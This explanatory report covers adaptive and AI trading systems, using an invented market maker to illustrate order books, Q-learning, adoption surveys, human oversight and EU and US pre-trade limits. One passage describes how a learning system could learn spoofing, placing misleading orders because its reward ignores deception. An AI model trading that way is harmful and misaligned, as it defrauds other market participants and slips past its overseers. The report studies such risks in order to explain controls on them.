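# Keeping self-adapting trading systems within their limits

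## How self-adapting trading systems work and where they are used

A self-adapting trading system, or adaptive trading system, is a computer program that buys and sells shares, bonds, currencies or other assets and changes its behaviour by learning from data or results, without a person rewriting its rules. Such systems developed from preprogrammed algorithms, whose rules and settings change only when a person changes them. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms have used preprogrammed algorithms for decades. Many firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions and are adding artificial intelligence to them, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that develops standards of good practice for wholesale markets.

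A trading program that adapts to changing markets may keep working where a fixed one would slowly stop earning. But a program that passed its tests in March may also act differently in April, even though nobody has edited it. Firms therefore hold trading programs within operating limits, which are measurable bounds on things like order size, the number of shares held, daily losses and the number of messages sent.

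### Orders, positions and market making

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, an electronic list of the orders that are still waiting for someone to trade against them. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side meets that price, the order joins the book and waits. A market order states only a quantity, and trades at once against the best prices in the book. Suppose the book for a share looks like this:

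| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | €50.02 | 900 |
| Sell | €50.01 | 600 |
| Buy | €49.99 | 500 |
| Buy | €49.98 | 800 |

The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, here two cents, and the midpoint is €50.00. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all 600 at €50.01 and another 400 at €50.02. The buyer pays €50,014, which is €14 more than the shares would cost at the midpoint, and the best selling price is now €50.02. A larger order uses up more of the sell orders in the book and moves the price more, so a fund with a lot to buy rarely sends a single order for all of it.

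A market maker keeps both a buy order and a sell order in the order book. If it buys 200 shares at €49.99 and sells them at €50.01, it earns €4. It risks losing money when it trades on only one side. If sellers keep arriving without buyers, the market maker's position grows. A position is the number of shares that a trader owns (a long position) or has sold without owning and must buy back (a short one). On a long position of 5,000 shares, a fall of ten cents costs €500, which equals the profit from buying and selling 200 shares 125 times in the example above. Market makers commonly respond to a growing long position by lowering both their prices a little, so that their next trade is more likely to be a sale.

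The example system is an invented market maker in one share. The share costs €50, and 2 million shares change hands each day. The system's usual order is for 200 shares, worth €10,000, and it sends up to 20 orders a second. Its position limit is 5,000 shares, worth €250,000, and its daily loss limit is €15,000. These amounts are small for a large trading firm, but the system could reach its position limit in 1.25 seconds if it sent only buy orders of the usual size at full speed and all 25 of them traded. The loss limit is further off, because the price would have to move €3, or 6%, against a full position.

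The position limit and the loss limit are operating limits, but the usual order of 200 shares is only a habit. A full set of limits would also cap the size of any one order and the rate of messages. Each limit is a number, so fixed code can check an order against it without judging whether the trade is a good idea. FMSB describes such checks, including price collars (which stop orders too far from the current price), maximum order sizes and position limits, as gateways outside the AI that act before any of its output reaches the market.

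### From a fixed schedule to a program that rewrites itself

Suppose a fund wants to buy 48,000 shares of the same company, 2.4% of a day's trading. A simple preprogrammed algorithm splits this into 240 orders of 200 shares and sends one every two minutes for eight hours. It sends each order whether the price has risen or fallen, so anyone who knows the schedule can predict all the orders before trading starts.

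A common refinement is to aim for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which averages the prices of all the day's trades and gives larger trades more weight. To come close to it, the algorithm trades more when the market trades more. If 15% of the day's volume usually trades in the first hour, the algorithm buys 7,200 of its 48,000 shares in that hour. The 15% is a forecast, and forecasting is usually the part of the algorithm that uses learning.

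In the mildest form of adaptation, the formula stays fixed and the program recalibrates its settings. Each night it might use the previous twenty days of data to recompute the share of daily volume that trades in the first hour. If that share rises from 15% to 17%, the program buys 8,160 shares of a 48,000-share order in the first hour instead of 7,200. Anyone with the data can check the new figure, even though no one approved it.

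At the next degree of adaptation, the formula is replaced by a model that staff train on data and retrain at intervals, say once a month. They compare the new version with the old one and decide whether to release it. The model does not change between releases. FMSB's example of a limited use of AI can work this way. In it, a VWAP algorithm takes its price and volume forecasts from AI models, while ordinary code splits the order and schedules and sends the parts. FMSB compares the role of these models to that of conventional statistical ones. A bad forecast here leads to a poorly timed order rather than a wildly wrong one.

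In a third degree of adaptation, the policy, which is the learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does, keeps learning while the system trades. There is no release date for a new version, because any trade may change how the system makes the next one. FMSB illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which two large dealers each deploy a learning agent to make markets in the bonds of medium-sized companies. Each agent learns from its own trades and from live prices, and adjusts its spreads, order sizes and quotes with limited human input. FMSB judges that this kind of autonomy would strain the existing rules, because it is unclear how a firm should test such a system or show that its controls are reasonable.

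The fourth degree belongs to LLM agents, programs built on a large language model that can plan and carry out several steps, including trades. Adaptation can change their text or code as well as numbers. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such agents adapt. They can use memory, storing market evidence and trading outcomes to retrieve later, and reflection, reviewing past trades for lessons to apply to the next ones. FinAgent, for instance, links market evidence with the price movements that followed, evaluates its earlier trades and recommends corrections. ATLAS rewrites the instructions of its central agent in response to late and noisy market feedback.

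Xia, You and colleagues (2026) use "self-evolution" in *Agentic Trading* for any update that an agent manages itself and keeps from one decision to the next. Only some of these updates are structural, meaning that they change the agent's strategy code, its procedure for updating or the organisation of the system. A firm that tracked only code versions would miss an update that only added to the agent's memory, even if the agent then traded differently.

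These degrees do not rank systems by sophistication. A very large neural network that stays frozen between releases is easier to describe precisely than a small table of numbers that changes with every trade. FMSB attributes the risk of AI to the scope and complexity of the task rather than to the technique. That seems right but incomplete, because the risk also depends on when a system can change and whether anyone has to agree to the change.

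### How a program learns from its own trades

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. At each step the program reads a state, which is a description of the situation. For the example system, the state might be its position and the direction of the last few trades. The program then takes an action, such as leaving its two quotes where they are. After, say, ten seconds, it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Here the reward is the profit or loss in euros over those ten seconds. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

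The program has to try other actions now and then to find out whether they would earn more, which is called exploration. A common method picks an action at random in a small share of decisions, such as one in twenty. Exploration loses no money in a simulator, but in a live market it sends real orders, including some that the program estimates to be worse choices.

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to turn rewards into a policy. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and the best action it has found in every state after that. After each step the program corrects a single entry:

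Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this rule, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for that new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far one result can move an estimate. The term in square brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest step and its previous value in the table.

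Suppose the example system learns in this way. It owns 2,000 shares and the price has been slipping, so the state is "long, price falling". For this state the table holds 12 for keeping both quotes in place and 11 for lowering both by a cent. The policy takes the higher number and keeps the quotes. A seller arrives, the system buys 200 more shares at €49.99, and the midpoint drops from €50.00 to €49.99. The first 2,000 shares lose a cent each and the new ones break even, so the reward is −20. The price then settles. In the new state, "long, price steady", the best entry in the table is 15. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9:

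new value = 12 + 0.1 × [ −20 + 0.9 × 15 − 12 ] = 12 + 0.1 × (−18.5) = 10.15

One loss of €20 has reduced the entry for keeping the quotes from 12 to 10.15. This is below the entry of 11 for lowering them, so the policy in that state is now to lower the quotes.

A preprogrammed market maker with the same 2,000 shares might follow a written rule to quote one cent either side of the midpoint until its position reaches 3,000 shares. On Monday, it and the learner trade with the seller in the same way, and each loses €20. On Tuesday the same situation arises. The preprogrammed algorithm quotes €49.99 and €50.01, as it did on Monday and will on Wednesday. The learner quotes €49.98 and €50.00. The seller trades with somebody else, and the learner now shows the lowest selling price in the market, which may help it to shed shares. By Thursday it may have gone back to its old quotes if lowering them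 has turned out badly. Exploration also adds some chance to the learner's choices, and two copies of the program that began the week with the same table would hold different tables by Friday if they had met different sellers.

None of this came near an operating limit. The position reached 2,200 of a permitted 5,000 shares, and the loss was €20 against a limit of €15,000. The limits restrict the policy to certain actions but don't determine which of those it takes. A developer who wants more control can build the limits into training, an approach known as constrained learning.

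Real markets have far too many states to list in a table, so developers usually train a neural network to estimate the values, which makes the system harder to follow. Correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, including some the program has never encountered. Another weakness, which FMSB raises in its bond scenario, is that an agent's own orders move the prices in its data, and the agent may treat that movement as a signal. It then trades faster, which pushes the price further and reinforces this response.

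### How far firms use such systems in 2026

Reports on AI in trading often fail to distinguish between four jobs: doing research, producing signals (forecasts that feed a trading decision), executing orders, and deciding what to buy and sell. AI is common in research and signal production and established in parts of execution, but it rarely makes the whole trading decision.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published in July 2026, cites evidence suggesting that trading firms use their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, rather than for fully autonomous trading. The Bank's explanation is that firms find it hard to predict what such systems will produce, and hard to validate them and keep them within limits when market conditions change quickly. In May, Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are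 mostly losing money* similarly reported that quantitative firms use language models to parse news and hedge funds use them to draft memos, but that people stay involved when real money is traded.

FMSB gave the fullest account of signals and execution in February 2026. Practitioners most often mentioned using AI as an input to a larger system, for instance to forecast prices, measure liquidity or estimate how often clients will accept a quote. The AI stays one step away from the market, and ordinary code sends the orders. FMSB also describes AI inside the execution logic, such as routers that choose between trading venues and split large orders. Firms ran many of these at scale before the recent advances in AI. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer combines several uses. A language model turns news and central-bank documents into a signal, but stays well back from the market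 because it responds too slowly. Reinforcement learning then helps execute orders and shift the prices clients receive, followed by fixed checks on position, size and price.

FMSB's review found no AI trading system that runs without human supervision, and no generative AI used directly in trading. The review draws on discussions with practitioners from FMSB's member firms and gives no counts, so it indicates what is typical but not how common any practice is. It also dates from the start of a year in which AI models improved a great deal.

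Academic prototypes also focus more on finding signals than on executing orders. All 20 LLM trading systems that Hua and colleagues compared have signal discovery as a core function, while only 3 have order execution as one. Most of the evidence on execution comes from backtests (runs on past data), historical replay or dry runs, with little testing against live costs and liquidity. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs reported for 47 of the 80 systems they examined most closely. Those costs can determine whether a program that trades hundreds of times a day makes any profit.

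Large financial firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times of 13 November. One exception is a company named Ai Funds, which launched an exchange-traded fund of US shares in the summer of 2026. The company's in-house agent, BAILA, makes the investment decisions, according to its chief executive, quoted in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*. Retail brokers also began to connect customers' AI agents to their platforms around the start of the year, as Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports. Those agents belong to the customers, so a survey of how financial firms use AI could easily miss them.

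Public contests give a rough idea of how well LLM agents trade on their own. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded US technology shares in four two-week contests, starting each one with $10,000. Bloomberg reported that the models together lost about a third of the money and made a profit in 6 of the 32 results. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The more lasting finding may be how differently the models behaved. Given the same prompt, one placed 158 trades and another placed 1,418.

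Most surveys of "agentic AI" in finance do not measure trading. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported, but neither figure shows what the agents do. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local licensed affiliates in July and August, and 30% of respondents reported using agentic AI. That 30% covers all uses, and HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* lists the main ones as data retrieval, drafting, software development, operational workflows and "some trading-related activities".

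The best of these surveys does ask about trades. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, published it in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out their answers:

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
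|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for executing trades, initiating payments or similar, now or planned within a year | 9% at most |

The 46% covers actions of any kind, in any department, not specifically orders in a market. Only the last row bears on trading, and even there 9% is an upper limit. The respondents include insurers and other firms that may hardly trade, and the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey also counts firms rather than trades. Ten respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A single large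 market maker with a learning policy could affect prices more than dozens of firms without one, and it might not have reported that policy as an "AI agent".

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By July the Bank's staff were working on a detailed study of agentic trading. According to the July report, firms may rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it begins to outperform traditional models in testing.

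Traders mostly expect to keep their jobs for now, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer at the asset manager Acadian, describes AI-driven execution that works alongside human oversight. Some of the people who run trading desks are less sure that this division will last. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm see hedging, risk-position management and bond markets as ready for automation, and one senior figure wonders whether eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager might replace ten traders.

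## What is lost when no person approves the trades

If eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager replace ten traders, the desk loses more than ten people's skill at choosing trades. A human trader also approves orders before they go out, notices when something looks odd, knows what is happening outside the market, refuses to do certain things, stops trading when that seems wise, and can explain later what happened. Nobody has to design these functions into a desk of people, but an unattended learning system has only the ones its developers built.

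### The rest of the trader's job

A person who approves an order compares it with its purpose. A trader about to buy 200 shares for a client who asked to sell will usually catch the mistake, because they remember the request. In the example system, the policy picks the action with the highest value and the system sends the order without this comparison. An order for 200 shares at €50.01 passes the fixed checks on size and price whether or not there was a reason to buy.

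A trader also notices things that nobody listed in advance, such as a price that has stayed still for too long. The example system reads only its position and the direction of the last few trades. If its data feed freezes and repeats the last price, its state becomes "long, price steady", which had the highest value in the earlier worked example. The system keeps quoting around a price that may be minutes old, and anyone with a working feed can trade against those outdated quotes. A developer can add a check for old data, but only after thinking of the problem.

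Without a person, it is harder to supply context, such as whether a source is reliable. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, then gave up the gain when the White House denied the rumour. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, presents this as a feedback loop in which trading models processed an unverified claim and reacted together. The study gives no figure for the models' share of the buying, and people could also have traded on the post. But a trader could at least ask who had posted it, while a model that turns headlines into a score checks the source only if someone has programmed it to.

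A person's ability to refuse a trade matters most when misconduct is profitable. Spoofing means placing orders one does not intend to trade, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. It is illegal, and a trader who knows this can decline to do it. AFM and FMSB both describe how a learning system could arrive at it by trial and error. Suppose the example system has 2,000 shares to sell. In one of its random trials it places a large buy order, other traders raise their prices, and it sells its shares at €50.02 instead of €50.01 before cancelling the buy order. The reward rises by €20, so the value the system assigns to that action rises too. The reward does not reflect that the buy order was misleading. Neither body claims to have caught a system doing this, but the Financial Conduct Authority gave the same worry as its reason for calling a human in the loop essential in *Composing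 the future*, a speech on technology in markets.

LLM agents are a partial exception, because their training makes them somewhat cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) reports that Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, taught Anthropic's model Claude how he trades and gave it a simulated $100,000 account. When Nvidia's shares jumped after the company reported its results, the agent decided not to buy and avoided an estimated $10,000 loss.

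A person can stop trading before any threshold is reached, because the afternoon feels wrong or a colleague has called, but a learning system can take only the actions its developers gave it. The example system can keep its quotes or lower them, but it cannot sit out the afternoon. Faults may also be hard to notice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told its examiners in November that an AI system may run normally in a technical sense while its actions do harm, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

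When a trade goes wrong, a manager can ask the trader why. The answer may be half remembered or self-serving, but the manager can question it and compare it with messages and notes. AFM finds that with complex models, it is no longer straightforward to establish why an order was sent at a particular moment.

### Twenty orders a second

If a fault made the example system buy without pause, with no position limit and every order trading, it would buy 4,000 shares a second, in 20 orders of 200 shares each. After one minute it would own 240,000 shares, worth €12 million, or 12% of the day's volume. In practice the price would climb as the system used up the sell orders, and the firm would then have to sell its shares into a market that had lost its largest buyer. A fall of 6.25 cents a share, about an eighth of one percent, would cost €15,000, the loss limit for the whole day.

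A person watching the screen would help only a little. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to notice the fault and five more to stop the system, the system will have bought 60,000 shares, worth €3 million, or twelve times its position limit. With the limit in force, the buying stops at 5,000 shares after 1.25 seconds, before the supervisor has noticed the fault.

If a person approves every order and spends five seconds on each, the system sends 12 orders a minute instead of 1,200. The fault then adds 2,400 shares a minute, and the approver sees 25 identical purchases before the position reaches 5,000. But a market maker cannot work with a five-second delay. When the price drops, it has to withdraw its buy order at €49.99 at once. If the withdrawal waits for approval, the system buys from whoever saw the drop first. A hundred approvers working in parallel would match the system's usual pace,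 but each order would still go out five seconds late.

How hard it is to have a person approve each trade depends on the kind of trading. The fund that buys 48,000 shares in 240 orders, one every two minutes, could easily have someone approve each order.

### What learning adds

A preprogrammed algorithm can also buy 4,000 shares a second, but staff can read its rules before they release it. If the rule is to quote one cent either side of the midpoint until the position reaches 3,000 shares, they can work out what the algorithm will do when it holds 2,900 shares in a falling market, and object. A learned policy has no such rules to read. Staff can find out what it does in a situation only by testing it in that situation, so whoever approves it is approving only the behaviour seen in the tests.

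Explaining a trade afterwards is also harder. The example learner lowered its quotes on Tuesday because its table held 10.15 for keeping them and 11 for lowering them. This fully explains the calculation but gives a manager little idea of whether the trade was sensible. The firm can give even this explanation only if it saved the table at that moment, since the next trade may overwrite the entry. AFM proposes minimum records for self-learning models: versions, retraining history, changes to the objective, and a log of human interventions. An LLM agent can give a reason in plain words, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what led to the order.

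FMSB accepts that there are practical limits to explaining complex models, and would rather firms monitored what the models produce. This works well for forecasts, because a firm can compare a forecast price with the price that followed even if it cannot trace how the model reached the forecast. It works less well for a policy that chooses actions, because nobody sees what would have happened if the system had quoted a different price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, goes further than FMSB. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA says that trading algorithms should be explainable and that the firm is responsible for explaining how AI affects their decisions.

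The third difficulty is that approval goes out of date. AFM notes that a self-learning system's actions may drift as the data or the market changes, even though its code stays the same. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, which may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. If a manager approved the example system on Monday, the system that traded on Tuesday was already slightly different.

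### Whether a person in the loop solves the problem

The OCC's framework, as National Law Review summarises it, distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system operate independently and is able, in practice, to intervene. Firms can also review trades afterwards.

In theory, approval before each trade gives the most control, but people stop looking. The OCC cautions that an approval may not be meaningful oversight if it amounts to little more than clicking a button. In its view, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system proposes. Reviewers are short of capacity when proposals arrive every few seconds and nearly all of them are fine. People do click past warnings, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 before sending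 a mistaken sell order to European markets. ESMA evidently expects this, since its briefing recommends that traders have to do something active, such as entering the order's details again, to override a soft block (a warning they can dismiss).

FMSB describes a subtler version in an invented case. An AI tool reads a firm's notes on a client, then gives the sales trader a short summary and advises offering that client worse prices. The trader may begin to rely on the summaries and stop applying commercial judgement. FMSB adds that traders can also rely too heavily on other aids. The evidence here is one well-known accident, some regulators' warnings and a hypothetical. It shows that approval by habit happens and that supervisors take it seriously, but not how often it happens on trading desks.

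Attentive people can also make a system less safe. Nesler's agent kept choosing large, steady companies, and he repeatedly overrode it to push it towards riskier trades, according to the Los Angeles Times. Once he had tuned it to his liking, it returned about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500. A month is too short to tell whether he improved the agent or just took more risk in a rising market.

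Supervision by a person who can step in suits faster systems, and it catches some faults that limits miss. Suppose a different fault makes the example system buy 200 shares at €50.01 and sell them at €49.99, ten times a second. Its position never exceeds 200 shares, so the position limit doesn't stop it. It loses €4 each time, or €40 a second, and reaches its daily loss limit after six and a quarter minutes. A supervisor who recognises the pattern and stops the system after one minute keeps the loss to €2,400.

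What is lost depends on how much one person has to watch. If the eight agents imagined in *AI could shrink trader roles* each placed 20 orders a second, as the example system does, their supervisors would face 160 orders a second. They would have to watch totals and alerts instead of individual orders, so they would see only what somebody had decided to measure.

Review after trading cannot prevent a loss, but it can reveal patterns such as spoofing, where each order looks ordinary by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of large, quickly cancelled orders with the trades on the other side of the book. Reviewers also don't have to hurry. If the system learns as it trades, though, a review at the end of the day may come after it has been rewarded for spoofing many times, which strengthens the habit.

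Regulators and practitioners disagree about human oversight less than their statements suggest, because they use similar words for different arrangements. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers at Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person approving everything agents do. She was speaking of agents that shop and pay as well as agents that trade. She said that existing frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary. For markets, she wants authorities to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do, perhaps with safeguards that could halt trading across a market.

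AFM calls ongoing human oversight essential. It says people must check that models are ethical and serve their intended purpose, and must stop them from acting on distorted signals or passing those signals on. This oversight does not require a person to approve every trade, so AFM could accept Breeden's point about speed. AFM also reports that AI agents still rarely trade with full autonomy, and that those that do usually work under approval and governance rules that people have designed.

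Practitioners say they keep human oversight. According to FMSB, intervention ultimately rests with human traders, and firms do not expect to hand supervision to AI in the near term. The oversight it describes consists largely of independent manual and automatic controls around the system. FESE (2025), the federation of European stock exchanges, comes closer to asking for approval, because it wants people to keep the final decision on matters such as trading strategies. A person can approve a strategy once and let it make thousands of trades, but if the system keeps learning, the strategy moves away from what that person approved.

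Breeden's argument is much stronger for a market maker than for a fund that buys a few shares a day, which can choose whether a person approves its trades. Some firms choose to skip approval. Abundance, a California hedge fund with a team of ten, runs some stock-picking strategies solely by AI, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. Its founder, Apoorva Mehta, argues that people can track only so many opportunities at once. The fund mostly trades its own capital, so for now its owners bear most of the losses from a mistake. Retail customers are moving the same way. The US chief executive of the broker Moomoo estimates that agents could execute some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. FMSB's assurances come from large wholesale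 firms and do not cover these traders.

### Who answers for the system

Under EU rules, an investment firm is responsible for its algorithmic trading, however its algorithms work. Its duties come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and RTS 6, the technical standard that sets out detailed duties for algorithmic trading. ESMA's briefing, which is not binding, explains what this means for a firm that buys or rents an algorithm. The firm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there, and the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

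Having a trader approve each order a system proposes does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. MiFID II defines such trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA interprets this to include any order for which a computer set an individual parameter, such as timing, price or quantity. If the example system proposes to sell 200 shares at €50.01 and a trader clicks "yes", that is algorithmic trading, and the rules on testing and controls apply in full. If the system only flags that the share looks cheap, and the trader then decides when, how many and at what price to buy and places the order by hand, that is not algorithmic trading.

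FMSB asks firms to assign each agent a clear owner for its code and a business owner who oversees its use and risk. AFM goes further for a future in which agents trade with one another and create new agents. Every agent able to send, change or cancel orders would have a sponsor of record, either a person or a company, and any new agent would inherit the regulatory status of the agent that created it.

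The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for most trading systems. It imposes strict duties, including human oversight, on uses that it classes as high-risk. In February 2026 ESMA wrote that AI-based algorithmic trading was not among them, although the list is reviewed annually. A trading system meant to interact directly with people may have to meet transparency duties. The example system deals only with an order book, so it would have no such duty, and its supervision obligations come from the trading rules.

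The main US guidance for banks on model risk changed in April. In February, FMSB had relied on the old version, SR 11-7, as technology-neutral guidance that covered AI models like any others. Its replacement, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the excluded models "novel and rapidly evolving" and tells banks to let their own risk management determine the controls. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they may do so for unsafe practices or breaches of law.

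The guidance therefore covers a price forecaster that is retrained monthly, but not an LLM agent that trades. It is less clear whether the guidance covers the example system. The system makes numerical estimates and generates no text, which suggests that it is covered, but practitioners also call such learners "agents", and the footnote defines neither of its terms.

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains. It creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that it directs examiners to ask whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, and recognises that a single validation may not be enough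 for systems whose behaviour changes. US regulators were already asking banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down, as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October. An independent trading firm that ran the same learner would still have to obey US securities rules, but the April guidance and the OCC's framework are written for banks.

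## Setting limits on orders, positions and losses

The people responsible for an unattended trading system have to state in advance what it may do, in a form that code can check. A firm usually starts from a mandate, a description in words of the system's task and the risk the firm accepts. For the example system, the mandate might be to "make a market in this one share, on a small scale, and lose no more on a bad day than the desk can absorb". "This one share" becomes a list with a single entry, and "a small scale" becomes a maximum order size and a maximum position. Setting the loss limit requires an estimate of how far the price can move on a bad day, and only the people who control the desk's capital can say how much loss the desk can absorb. If the mandate also required the system to treat other traders fairly, nobody could turn that requirement into a number.

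### The checks that EU and US rules require

RTS 6, which is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets the minimum for firms in the EU, and the UK has kept a version of it. Before a firm releases a trading algorithm, it must limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of venues it uses. Article 15 then requires pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market:

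| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from a reference price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares |
| Maximum message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends |
| Throttle on repeated execution | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, until a designated person switches it on again |

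Value and volume need separate limits because share prices differ so much. An order for 1,000 shares is worth €50,000 at €50 a share and €5 million at €5,000 a share.

The throttle can stop a fault that the other four controls miss. In the fault described earlier, the example system buys 200 shares at €50.01 and sells them at €49.99 ten times a second, and every order has an ordinary size and price. A throttle that switched the strategy off after 100 such round trips in a minute would end the fault after ten seconds, with a loss of €400. The limit is hard to choose because a market maker that is working properly also buys and sells the same share all day.

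ESMA expects firms to apply all five controls to every instrument they trade by algorithm, and to justify any omission in their annual self-assessment. The controls also cover a market maker's quotes, since anyone can trade against a quote as soon as it reaches the market. A firm can't rely on the exchange's checks alone.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which traders call the market access rule, in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to others. They must reject any order that would take a customer's total exposure, or their own, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. These checks must remain under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions,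 and the chief executive must certify them every year.

The US rule does not name a message limit or a throttle, and Article 15 does not name a check for duplicates. A duplicate check would be hard to apply to the example system, which repeatedly sends orders for 200 shares. Both rules let the firm set the numbers. In 2014 the SEC's staff said only that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary. ESMA wants a documented method, based on quantitative data, that takes account of the type of trading, the firm's tolerance for risk, the market's liquidity and volatility, and the full range of signals that might drive the algorithm, including signals from AI. For a learning system, this means basing the limits on everything the policy could do rather than on its recent trading.

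### Limits for the example system

The example system's position limit is 5,000 shares, worth €250,000. That is 0.25% of the shares traded in a day, so the system could normally sell a full position without moving the price much.

The loss limit depends on how much the share price usually moves in a day. Suppose its daily movements have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 2%. On a full position of €250,000, one standard deviation is €5,000, so the daily loss limit of €15,000 is three standard deviations.

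A loss limit of €5,000 would stop a system with a full position about one day in six, even if the system worked perfectly. If price movements followed a normal distribution, a loss of more than three standard deviations, or €15,000, would occur about one day in 740. Real prices make large moves more often than a normal distribution implies, but a market maker rarely holds its full position all day. If the example system loses €15,000, a fault is therefore a more likely explanation than bad luck, and the limit should bring in a person.

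Losses can exceed the €15,000 limit. If the price falls 10% in one jump, a full position loses €25,000 before any code can react. The firm must also count losses on shares the system still holds, because otherwise a system that never sold at a loss would never reach its limit.

A maximum order size of 1,000 shares, worth €50,000, is five times the usual order. This lets the system reduce a position quickly, while a single mistaken order can use up only a fifth of the position limit. A price collar of 1% allows orders between €49.50 and €50.50 when the midpoint is €50. The system normally quotes one cent from the midpoint, so the collar doesn't block its usual orders. One mispriced order for 1,000 shares can cost at most €500 more than it should, and it would take 30 of them to reach the loss limit.

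| Limit | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | 1,000 shares (€50,000) | Five times the usual order |
| Price collar | 1% (€49.50 to €50.50) | Fifty times the usual distance from the midpoint |
| Position | 5,000 shares (€250,000) | 0.25% of daily volume |
| Daily loss | €15,000 | Three standard deviations on a full position |

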